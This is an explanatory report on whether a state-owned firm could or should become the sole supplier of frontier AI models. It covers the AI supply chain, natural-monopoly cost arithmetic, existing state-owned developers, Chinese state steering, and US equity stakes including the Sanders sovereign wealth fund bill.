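# State ownership and a single supplier of frontier AI models

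## What would it mean for a state-owned firm to be the only supplier of frontier AI models?

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that can serve as the base for many products. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China develop nearly all of them and compete to sell access. If a state-owned firm were the sole supplier in a country or alliance, it would replace that competition there as the only permitted or practical source of frontier models.

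No country has a state-owned firm as its only supplier of frontier AI models, but public ownership of AI is now debated politically. In May 2026 the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued for nationalising parts of the AI industry. Khanna (2026) replied in *Who should own AI?*, a column for Singapore's Straits Times, that the state should regulate the industry and leave running it to others. The choice of which parts to nationalise matters a good deal, because owning one part does not mean owning the rest.

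### From chips to products

The model supply chain runs from chips to finished products. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, divides it into five layers: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. The model layer includes pre-training, post-training and running the model for users, and different companies can do each of these.

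The supply chain begins with chips built for the parallel arithmetic that AI needs. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design them. Nvidia's designs made up over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Most of these designers own no chip factory. They send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes nearly all leading AI chips and packages them with fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC and the memory makers need to print the finest features onto silicon. Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

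Compute, the capacity to train and run models, comes from chips in data centres, which supply them with power, cooling and fast connections. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, and Chinese companies together just over 5%, though that estimate, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad.

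The companies that use compute often don't own it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. OpenAI was nonetheless probably the largest user among developers at the end of 2025, with the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, by the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic rents from Google, which sells a competing model.

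Once a developer has the compute, it can begin pre-training. It runs an enormous quantity of text, code and images through a neural network and gradually adjusts the numbers inside it to improve the network's predictions of what comes next. Training produces a final set of these numbers, called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run the model. A government that wanted to own a frontier model would therefore need the weights above all, and to be the only supplier it would also have to keep others from copying them.

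A pre-trained model continues a text fluently but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on selected examples of good answers, ratings of the model's own answers, and tasks with checkable results, such as programming problems. This stage improves the model's skills. The developer also determines at this stage which requests the model refuses and how it handles contested subjects, so whoever directs post-training has the most direct control over the model's behavior.

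The same company normally does both kinds of training, and the number of such companies has grown. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Eight developers now offer the best-performing model at some price point, up from two about three years earlier. A cheap, middling model can be the best at its price, so the group at the very top is probably smaller. Gambacorta and Shreeti's *Unpacking the AI supply chain* names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta as the dominant firms in mid-2025.

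Running a trained model for users, called inference, takes compute for every request. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for inference and half for research and training. Another company can also run the developer's models, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models for its own customers. Under such arrangements, the developer may be unable to move the chips to other work, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

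The last layer is products such as chatbots, coding assistants, legal search tools and software that drafts a hospital's letters. The firms that make them are downstream of the model developer. Many pay for access to a model without holding its weights. Others build on open-weight models, which anyone can run and modify because the developers publish the weights. Gambacorta and Shreeti describe a thriving layer in which one product can still take most of a narrow market, as ChatGPT did with 60% of the chatbot market in 2024. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the model it runs on, so it competes with some of the firms that buy access to its models.

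### Ownership, control, number and reach

Arguments about the state and AI often treat several questions as one. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the free-market R Street Institute, describes a recurring demand that powerful technology be "centrally managed, or potentially even owned by the government", as though ownership were a stronger form of management. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) uses "nationalize" for proposals that the government take stakes in AI companies, including one for a 5% stake.

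It is clearer to ask separately who owns the supplier, who controls its decisions, how many suppliers there are, and how many stages of the supply chain one firm holds. Cases from AI and older industries show that the answers occur in many different combinations.

ASML, a privately owned company whose shares trade on the stock market, is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines some chipmakers need. Its monopoly covers one stage of the chip supply chain. The United States and several of its allies restrict where the machines can be exported, but they do not own the company.

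The Norwegian state is the majority shareholder in Equinor, an oil company that competes with private companies such as Shell and ExxonMobil. Equinor works at several stages of the industry, finding, pumping, refining and trading oil.

In February 1942, American car companies stopped making cars for civilians on the orders of the War Production Board, a federal agency, and switched to military work. The state decided what Ford, General Motors and Chrysler made, but they remained separate companies and kept their owners.

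Systembolaget, Sweden's alcohol retailer, is a sole state supplier, though of a much simpler product than AI. The Swedish state owns the company outright, and the law makes it, with narrow exceptions, the only retailer that may sell wine, spirits and strong beer to take home. It makes none of these drinks itself but buys them from private producers, many of them foreign. Swedes may also bring alcohol home from Denmark or Germany.

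Individual firms have been taking on more stages of the AI supply chain. Frost and colleagues used a language model to classify the annual filings of the large listed American companies, and found that the average company worked in two of the five layers in the early 2000s and works in three or four now. A sole state supplier could be as narrow as Systembolaget, if it trained a model and licensed the weights to private cloud companies, or as broad as Google, with its own chip designs, data centres and consumer products. Both would be monopolies over frontier models, but they would affect everyone else in the chain quite differently.

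### State-owned firms and their near relations

A state-owned firm is a company with its own legal identity in which a government holds full or controlling ownership. The leading international standard, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024), uses a somewhat wider definition that covers any enterprise the state owns or controls. Control can come from a majority of the votes, the power to appoint most of the board or the chief executive, or a veto that gives decisive influence. A "golden share", which carries special rights of this sort, counts only if the rights go far enough, which the OECD leaves to judgement in each case. National definitions also differ, which was a problem for Arikan, Medina and Ruiz Casas, who applied a single definition across countries in *Building a global dataset on state-owned enterprises*.

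The OECD says that genuine regulation does not normally amount to state control. A licensing rule for all AI developers would therefore leave them privately owned and controlled. The OECD adds that monopoly rights granted by the state may in some cases give it control in practice. It does not explain why, but a firm has good reason to do what the government wants if its whole business depends on a permission the government can withdraw. Ownership, control and the number of suppliers are separate questions, but the answer to one can affect the others.

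Soft nationalization falls between regulation and state ownership. It means growing state control over firms that stay privately owned, through contracts, security rules, licences or minority stakes. Hard nationalization transfers ownership and control of a private firm to the state. Neither creates a monopoly by itself. A government that took over one of several developers would still have to merge, close or bar the others to become the only supplier.

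A minority shareholding without special rights gives a government very little control. Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a stake of that size. It would be worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, according to figures quoted by Techdirt. The government would share in OpenAI's profits, but with only ordinary voting rights it could not outvote the holders of the other 95%.

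Unlike a state-owned firm, a government agency is part of the state. It typically spends a budget approved by the legislature, and its staff answer to ministers. A defence ministry that trained a model for its own officers would be a developer, but it would supply nobody else. In identifying state-owned firms, the OECD looks for economic activity, which means offering goods or services in a market that a private operator could, at least in principle, serve for profit. A monopolist can meet that condition too.

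National laboratories do research for the government and don't have large numbers of paying customers. The US Department of Energy, for example, owns Los Alamos, funds most of its work and hires a contractor to run it. Such a laboratory might well train a frontier model, but selling access to millions of people and firms, with prices, contracts and customer support, is a company's job.

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm, whoever owns it, can serve at lower total cost than two or more firms could. Water pipes are the usual example, because a second network under the same streets would cost nearly as much as the first and bring no extra water. Governments have often owned natural monopolies, but they have also left some in private hands and regulated the price. They have also created monopolies for reasons other than cost, as Sweden did with wine. Economists disagree about whether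 frontier AI, with its very high training costs, is a natural monopoly.

### Where the monopoly would stop

A state-owned firm would be the only supplier only within its own country's jurisdiction. If the United States had a sole supplier, Chinese developers would still make models, and American developers would do the same if China had one. Allied governments could share a supplier, either by owning it jointly or by having one government's firm serve the rest.

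If residents could freely use foreign models, the state firm would be the only domestic producer but not the only supplier. Sole supply requires a law that bars foreign frontier models, or a practical obstacle with the same effect, such as security rules that no foreign supplier can meet. People find ways around such barriers. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025, despite export controls. Open-weight models would be harder to keep out than chips because they are files and don't have to be physically carried.

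The word "frontier" also limits what the state could monopolize, and the models it covers keep changing. The OECD finds that a model developer stays at the frontier of quality and price for only a few months. A law that reserved frontier models to the state would need a test for them, perhaps the amount of compute used in training, which several governments already use to decide which models fall under their rules. If the threshold stayed fixed while compute became cheaper, the state's monopoly would eventually cover quite ordinary software. If the threshold rose with the technology, private firms could keep selling models slightly less advanced than the best.

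Almost any state-owned firm with a monopoly on frontier models would still depend on near-monopolists further up the supply chain, because it would need chips that TSMC makes with ASML's machines.

A country's sole, state-owned supplier could affect how fast models improve there, what users pay, and whether downstream firms can count on access to a model whose owner may also compete with them. It could also change how hard the weights are to steal and how much damage a single failure does. As owner, the government would have a say over a tool that its citizens use to write, search and make decisions, and someone would have to be able to check how the government used it. The evidence for these effects is indirect and comes from economic theory, state involvement in AI that falls short of monopoly, and older state monopolies in other industries.

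## Does the economics of AI favour a single supplier anyway?

If one company could supply frontier models at a lower cost than several, a country might end up with a single supplier without any government planning it. A state that then bought the company would take over an existing monopoly instead of creating one. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. Their case was largely theoretical, and three years of competition between private developers now provide some evidence against it.

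### Why one firm might be cheaper

The argument begins with the fixed cost of training, which stays the same however many questions the finished model answers. It covers compute, data and researchers' salaries. Vipra and Korinek used an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a revised study, cited research showing that spending on compute for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year.

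Running a model costs little per request compared with training it. As a developer sells more, the training cost is spread over more requests, so the average cost per request falls. This economy of scale puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because they must spread a similar training cost over fewer customers.

AI also has economies of scope. A model that checks computer code can also plan a holiday or copyedit an essay, with fairly cheap adjustments. A developer that already serves programmers can therefore move into another trade for much less than a company that has to train a model first.

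Scarce inputs add to the early developers' lead. These developers have secured large amounts of compute, some hold data that nobody else can get, and they employ many of the few people who know how to train a frontier model. Korinek and Vipra point out that researchers want to work where the compute is, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to move.

Feedback from users is the weakest part of the argument. Conversations with a model can become training data, so a popular model could improve faster and attract more users. But this data is not the main source of improvement, according to Korinek and Vipra, and a ChatGPT user, unlike a telephone user, gains little when somebody else joins. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who found that data feedback can even favour the firm that is behind, if the value of extra data falls quickly enough.

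### The test, with numbers

To test for a natural monopoly, compare one firm's total cost with the combined cost of several. Suppose that every firm has the cost function

C(q) = F + cq

where q is the quantity it sells, F is the cost of training and c is the cost of running the model for one more unit. If n firms divide a total quantity Q, they spend nF + cQ between them. A single firm spends F + cQ. It saves (n − 1)F, which is what the other firms would have spent on training models of their own.

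The numbers below are invented. One unit is a million tokens, which are the word fragments developers use to measure and price text. Running the model costs $1 per unit.

| Units sold | Training cost per firm | Average cost with one supplier | Average cost with four equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | $10 billion | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| 200 billion | $10 billion | $1.05 | $1.20 |
| 200 billion | $100 billion | $1.50 | $3.00 |

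In the small market, a single supplier halves the average cost. When the market grows tenfold, four suppliers still spend $30 billion more on training than one would, but that adds only 15 cents per unit. If training also becomes ten times as expensive, the single supplier's advantage returns in full. The natural-monopoly argument therefore weakens only if demand grows faster than training costs.

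With this cost function, one firm can always supply the whole market most cheaply, whatever its size, but a large enough market can still support several. Suppose training costs $10 billion and each unit sells for $1.50, which is 50 cents more than it costs to run. The small market then yields $10 billion above running costs, just enough to pay for one developer's training, and the large one yields $100 billion, enough for ten. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek thought a single producer would be efficient in principle because it avoids duplicate training, but they expected that a very large market might support more than one.

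Anthropic's accounts give some idea of which market a real developer resembles. In the first half of 2026 the company had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of this went on research and development, and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Each of the four suppliers in the small market above spends a third of its money on running its model, compared with five-sixths in the large market with cheap training. By this measure Anthropic looks more like a firm in the small market, where duplication is expensive. OpenAI, which used about half its compute for inference in 2025, falls in between.

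Merging four such companies would not necessarily save half their compute. Much of their research goes into future models, and different laboratories try different things, so not all of it is duplicated. A single supplier might want to run many of the same experiments.

The assumption that each unit costs the same to run is also doubtful. Anthropic's operating expenses reached $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than its revenue. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company blamed its operating loss mainly on compute bought under short-term commitments, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. If the running cost per unit rises steeply enough as a firm expands, two smaller firms can be cheaper than one big one. But an industry-wide chip shortage wouldn't have this effect, because a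 single supplier serving the same customers would need nearly as many chips as several competing firms combined.

### What the market has done since 2023

When Vipra and Korinek first wrote, GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. A year later, 14 companies had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a public leaderboard where people compare two answers without knowing which model wrote them. The best models had become close substitutes. In September 2024 the top-ranked model, from OpenAI, had only a 52% chance of beating Google DeepMind's and a 57% chance of beating the model in fifth place. Elon Musk's company xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

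Korinek and Vipra described competition between AI developers as close to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling the same product undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of one more unit. Many observers thought that developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Meta went further and gave its model weights away.

Between 2024 and 2025, the two economists changed their description of the market more than their theory of it. In 2024 they explained that rising training costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, while better models make the market larger. They could not tell which would happen faster. *Concentrating intelligence* (2025), the version published in the journal Economic Policy, reported "fierce competition" but still warned that economies of scale and scope might create natural monopolies later.

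Entry has continued since then. The OECD found that the number of developers grew from 9 to 47, and the number at the frontier of quality and price from 2 to 8. The number of language models in active use rose from 22 to 453 between January 2024 and April 2026. Quality-adjusted prices fell steeply. These figures are good evidence that companies can enter the market, but weaker evidence about market power, because a developer with few customers counts as much as OpenAI. The OECD notes that data on market shares is hard to find, but it still calls the market "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few firms dominate it.

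Developers have also kept undercutting each other. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, read OpenAI's own chart as showing that, without the cut, the model would have offered worse value than one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anthropic dropped a planned price increase for one of its models. Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, attributed both OpenAI's cut and Anthropic's decision to pressure from China. In September the two companies released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other, according to *What AI slowdown?* (2026) in Fortune. Lower prices have also increased demand (Mills, 2026, *Cheap, powerful AI models are increasing usage*), and a larger market can support more developers.

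A price war can still end in a monopoly. If prices fall to running costs, nobody recovers the cost of training, and some firms eventually have to leave. Korinek and Vipra compare this with the early internet platforms, many of which lost money for years before one or a few survivors dominated each market. They see signs of the same pattern in AI. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar arrangements with two other developers.

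The largest developers are in no immediate danger of this. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million, but the company still made an adjusted profit, which excludes stock-based pay and the cost of a donation programme. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the prospectus for the company's share sale, puts its funds on hand at about $131 billion. Smaller developers without such reserves would probably leave the market first.

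Forecasts for the market differ, but few are for a single supplier. *Dream machine* (2026), a study of the creative industries, says the market tends towards natural monopoly but expects it to consolidate to two or three developers. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts a market more like an electricity grid, with several providers charging nearly the same low price. The first gives more weight to the cost of data centres and training, and the second to how easily customers can switch models.

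### What could still tip the market

AI models now help to build their successors, so the developer with the best model may also improve fastest. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. It may be the most powerful force towards a single supplier, though the cost function leaves it out. In the extreme case, a model that could improve itself without human help would leave competitors ever further behind and create a large monopoly. On Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company's central plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

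The loop would have to be strong to produce a monopoly. Suppose better models let the leader do research 50% faster than its nearest rival. Each year it would gain six months of progress, measured at the rival's pace. The rival could recover some of that by hiring the leader's staff, reading published research or using the leader's products. The rival's own models would also speed up its work. Korinek and Vipra add that a monopoly would require that further progress not become harder too quickly, or the leader would slow down before the others did.

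A leading developer could make it harder for competitors to catch up by keeping its best models for its own researchers. The OECD's figures would not show such a lead, because they cover models that customers can buy. Selective release has a similar but milder effect. Anthropic gave its Mythos models only to a chosen group of companies, for cybersecurity reasons, and the OECD warns that such early partnerships can confer an undue competitive advantage. But a model kept entirely in-house earns nothing from customers, and developers have very large costs to cover.

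Most of those bills are for compute. By September 2026 Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, according to Nolan. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company's plans include its own data centres. Long contracts protect an established developer from the high short-term prices that a newcomer has to pay, so in the example the newcomer faces a higher c as well as the full F.

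The same contracts could also ruin a leader. Anthropic must pay for its compute for years, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Rivals have been able to take advantage of this, and by October 2026 OpenAI was gaining ground on Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026). But the OECD expects that switching suppliers could cost more as AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, become part of companies' computer systems.

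The OECD worries more about the chips and cloud services that every developer needs. According to figures it cites for 2023, Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. Many leading technology firms also own AI models and popular software, so they can favour their own models, bundle them with other products, or withhold inputs that rivals need. Few newcomers could match the spending of the five largest American technology companies, which made $400 billion of capital investments in 2025 and are forecast to make $660 billion in 2026.

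Concentration of this kind is more likely to leave a few suppliers than one. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with each other, and each has reason to keep a good model available to its own cloud customers. As long as they own separate stocks of compute, no developer can serve the whole market without renting from its rivals. That would change if one owner, or a government, controlled who gets the chips.

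### Why a natural monopoly need not belong to the state

If the market did come down to one firm, an unregulated private monopolist could charge far more than its costs, and people would use AI less than they should. Governments have long dealt with this problem in electricity and water by regulating private companies. If a regulator set the price at the running cost of $1, the firm would never recover its $10 billion for training unless taxpayers made up the difference. Regulators therefore usually set a price close to average cost, including a reasonable return for investors. In the large market with cheap training, that price would be a little over $1.05.

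Vipra and Korinek proposed regulation of this sort for leading developers. A developer's licence could depend on complying with price caps, meeting standards for safety and reliability, and serving all customers on equal terms. If other measures failed, the government could break up a developer, as the United States did with the telephone company AT&T. They also wanted regulators to keep the market contestable, so that the threat of new entry restrains even a dominant firm, for example by stopping that firm from selling below cost to drive out rivals. But a company that trains a model and fails can't recover the money it spent on training, so the threat of entry becomes less credible as training gets more expensive.

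Price regulation has well-known faults, and AI would make some of them worse. The firm knows its costs better than the regulator does, and in AI those costs change quickly. The firm has a reason to build more than it needs if the permitted return is too high. If politicians press for too low a price, the firm will invest too little or let quality slip. A large monopolist can also spend heavily on lobbying.

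State ownership would solve only part of this. A government that owned the supplier could inspect its accounts and would have no private shareholders to stop from overcharging. But the supplier's managers would still know more than ministers about what a model ought to cost, and ministers would still be tempted to hold prices down before an election. Supporters of state ownership therefore need a reason besides natural monopoly, such as security or public control over how the models behave.

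The example also shows how inefficient a single supplier could become before it lost its cost advantage. In the large market with cheap training, one supplier has an average cost of $1.05 per unit, against $1.20 for four. If the lack of competition let its running cost rise from $1 to $1.15 per unit, it would lose that advantage. In the small market, its running cost could rise to $2.50 before four suppliers became cheaper. The same arithmetic applies to private and state-owned monopolists.

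## Which AI developers do governments own or direct today?

Several governments already own AI developers or pay public institutions to make models. None of these developers has a monopoly at home, and none makes models as capable as the best from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China's private developers come much closer in capability, and the Chinese state directs them without owning them. The United States owns part of a chipmaker but, as of December 2026, no part of a frontier developer.

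### Developers that governments own or fund

| Country | Developer | Owner | Model | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Technology Innovation Institute | Abu Dhabi government, in full | Falcon | Close to the best open-weight models in 2023, far behind since |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain | Public Investment Fund, controlling stake | ALLaM | Far behind, with a focus on Arabic |
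| Russia | Sberbank | Russian state, 50% plus one share | GigaChat | Behind, with a focus on Russian |
| China | China Telecom | State-owned parent group, majority stake | TeleChat | Behind China's private developers |
| China | China Mobile | State-owned parent group, majority stake | Jiutian | Behind China's private developers |
| Switzerland | ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre | Federal institutions | Apertus | Far behind |
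| Spain | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | Central government 60%, the rest Catalan public bodies | ALIA | Far behind |
| Singapore | AI Singapore | Government programme at a public university | SEA-LION | Recent versions adapt foreign open-weight models |

Of these, Abu Dhabi has come closest to the frontier. Its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in September 2023, and for a time the model led a public ranking of open-weight models. The Falcon models of 2024 and 2025 were much smaller. In 2025 MBZUAI, a public university in the same emirate, made a reasoning model, K2 Think, by further training an open-weight model from Alibaba. G42, another Abu Dhabi developer, is hard to classify because the UAE's national security adviser chairs it and its shareholders include both a state fund and Microsoft.

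Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, competes in AI with Yandex, a private company. Sberbank published the weights of a very large model in November 2025, but sanctions make it hard for any Russian developer to buy the best chips. Saudi Arabia's Humain, which the Public Investment Fund set up in May 2025, puts much of its effort into data centres.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), an article by a security technologist and a data scientist, counts Switzerland, Spain and Singapore among the countries that already run public AI labs. Their projects have different aims. The developers of Switzerland's Apertus published their training methods as well as the weights, so that anyone can check how they made the model. Spain's ALIA concentrates on Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician, and Singapore's SEA-LION on the languages of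 Southeast Asia. A model can serve these purposes well even if it is years behind the frontier.

Other governments hold, or may soon hold, small stakes in private developers. France's public investment bank owns part of Mistral AI. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) describes how President Macron courted investors while French officials promoted the company at an international summit. India gives its developers public money and compute. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) cites reports that the government could take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return.

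### How much of the gap is money?

The compute used in training gives a rough measure of how far behind the public models are. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) for each token of text. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations

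Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 80 times as many as Apertus. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, two months before Apertus came out. A public institute had released Falcon 180B in 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model. By the same rule of thumb, Falcon took nearly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fifth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. The gap between public projects and the leader therefore grew from a factor of about five to about 80 in two years, as frontier developers raised their spending enormously and public projects did not.

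Singapore set aside S$70 million, about US$52 million, for its language-model programme in 2023. Anthropic spent about 170 times that on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. A private company with Singapore's budget would not have reached the frontier either, so we can learn almost nothing about public ownership from SEA-LION not reaching it.

Abu Dhabi is harder to explain, because it could afford to spend far more. Its state investment company, MGX, has bought shares in OpenAI and xAI. The emirate's leaders may have judged that money alone would not bring their own institute to the frontier, or they may have thought shares in the leading companies were a better investment.

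None of the developers in the table has ever had the compute, staff and paying customers that a government would acquire by taking over OpenAI, so their record is a poor guide to how OpenAI would perform under state ownership. Their record is more useful for judging what would happen if a government barred foreign models and relied on its existing public laboratory. Users in Switzerland or Spain would then have a much weaker model, at least until the government multiplied the laboratory's budget.

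### How China directs developers it does not own

China's leading developers are private. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and belongs mainly to its founder, while Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, has shareholders worldwide. Schneier and Sanders say open-source and Chinese competitors are only a few months behind the leading American labs. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the Chinese government's approach to the country's AI companies as "state steering". Chinese officials can influence private companies in so many ways that they seldom need to own them.

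One way the Chinese state acquires stakes in AI developers is through investment. A national fund for the AI industry started in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. In March 2025, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu AI, one of the better-known model developers. Each city hoped to attract some of the company's business. The investments gave Zhipu several state-backed shareholders, none with control.

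The Chinese state also holds very small stakes that carry special rights. In April 2021 a state-backed company took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and one of its three board seats. A similar company took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in early 2023. Officials wanted these shares mainly to supervise news and video, but ByteDance also makes Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots, so a state appointee sits on the board of what is now a major AI developer. Without special rights, the 5% stake that OpenAI has discussed with the US government would carry less influence than these 1% stakes.

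The Chinese government may have more influence over AI developers through compute than through shares, because American export controls have made good chips scarce in China. A developer that cannot get enough chips on the open market has good reason to choose projects that officials will support. Several Chinese cities give young companies vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting compute, and Frazier notes that the state also offers preferential access to computing infrastructure. According to The Cairo Review, the agency that supervises China's central state-owned firms is pressing them to invest more in compute. The current five-year plan provides for the government to buy and lease compute, and for a national system to monitor capacity and send work to where there is some to spare.

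Chinese state bodies and state-owned firms are also important customers. In March 2026 the government restricted their use of OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, on security grounds. Such restrictions can close a large part of the Chinese market to a product without banning its sale.

Registration gives the Chinese state its most direct influence over AI models. Since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public has had to file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. The rules require answers to respect "core socialist values", so developers have to build the state's limits into post-training. A government can therefore have much of an owner's control over content while private investors pay for the model.

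China's state-owned firms help to spread private models. The three big telecom companies have their own models, but in February 2025 they all began to offer DeepSeek's through their cloud services. The government has also named a "national team" of 15 companies, each supposed to lead in a particular field, such as speech or facial recognition.

China has many suppliers. Its regulators had approved 117 generative models by April 2024. They could in principle refuse registration to every developer except one state-owned firm, but so far they have used registration to control what models produce rather than to limit their number.

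The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has good reasons to stop short of a takeover. The best Chinese labs depend on elite engineers, contact with foreign research, commercial customers and freedom to experiment. If a takeover drove away a lab's best researchers or made it answer mainly to officials, the lab could fall behind even with privileged access to state compute. The Cairo Review cites as evidence Chinese policy documents, which stress attracting talent, reforming pay, letting people move between companies and research institutes, and supporting private firms.

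The documents are good evidence that Chinese officials worry about talent, but they can't show what a takeover would do, because China has not taken over any of its leading AI labs.

The telecom companies are a more direct comparison. China Mobile had revenue of more than a trillion yuan (about $145 billion) in 2024 and works under the same regulators and export controls as DeepSeek, yet it offered DeepSeek's model alongside its own. A shortage of money can't fully explain this, although China Mobile also has to pay for a national phone network and may have spent little on its models. State ownership could have slowed it down, but so could being a phone company, since the privately owned AT&T and Verizon have not built frontier models either.

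A sole supplier would also leave researchers with fewer choices. An engineer who dislikes working for China Telecom can move to Alibaba or DeepSeek. If one state-owned firm had the only frontier laboratory in the country, the same engineer would have to emigrate, change fields or stay. The firm might keep people it would otherwise lose to domestic rivals, but those who did leave would probably work for another country.

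### American stakes and proposals

The American debate about government ownership of AI companies followed a deal with the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the US government bought 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly using grants that Intel had already won under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support chip factories. The deal made the government Intel's largest shareholder, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*, but gave it no seat on the board. By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400%, though chip stocks in general had also done well, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

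In May 2026 the Commerce Department also agreed to give nine quantum-computing companies about $2 billion in grants in exchange for shares. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Cato Institute estimate that the government had stakes of some kind in roughly 20 private companies by June. President Trump had also ordered officials in February 2025 to plan a sovereign wealth fund, a state fund that holds investments for the public. No such fund existed by June 2026, according to *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (Beecher Local, 2026), so the government had no obvious place to put shares in AI companies.

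#### Senator Sanders's 50%

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger stake in a speech on June 1, 2026, printed in the Congressional Record as *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). He introduced the bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on June 18. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, on companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI. The bill counts chips and data centres as AI business, along with models, so the tax would probably apply to Nvidia as well as OpenAI.

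Each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million, and a founder who owned 20% of it would be left with 10%. The company would pay no cash. Whenever it issued more shares later, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number so that the public kept its half. A company with other large businesses, such as Google, would first have to split off its AI business.

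Bernie Sanders's Senate office estimated the total value of these shares at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The fund would pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion, which is a little over $1,000 per American.

The bill would also give the government a great deal of control. With half the votes, the government could block anything that needs a majority, and it could pass such a measure with the support of one small shareholder. A seven-member commission would cast these votes and choose directors. The president would appoint its members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders and could remove them only for specific failings, such as neglect of duty. The directors the commission chose could put workers' welfare, public safety or fair competition ahead of profit. The companies would very likely count as state-owned under the OECD's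 definition.

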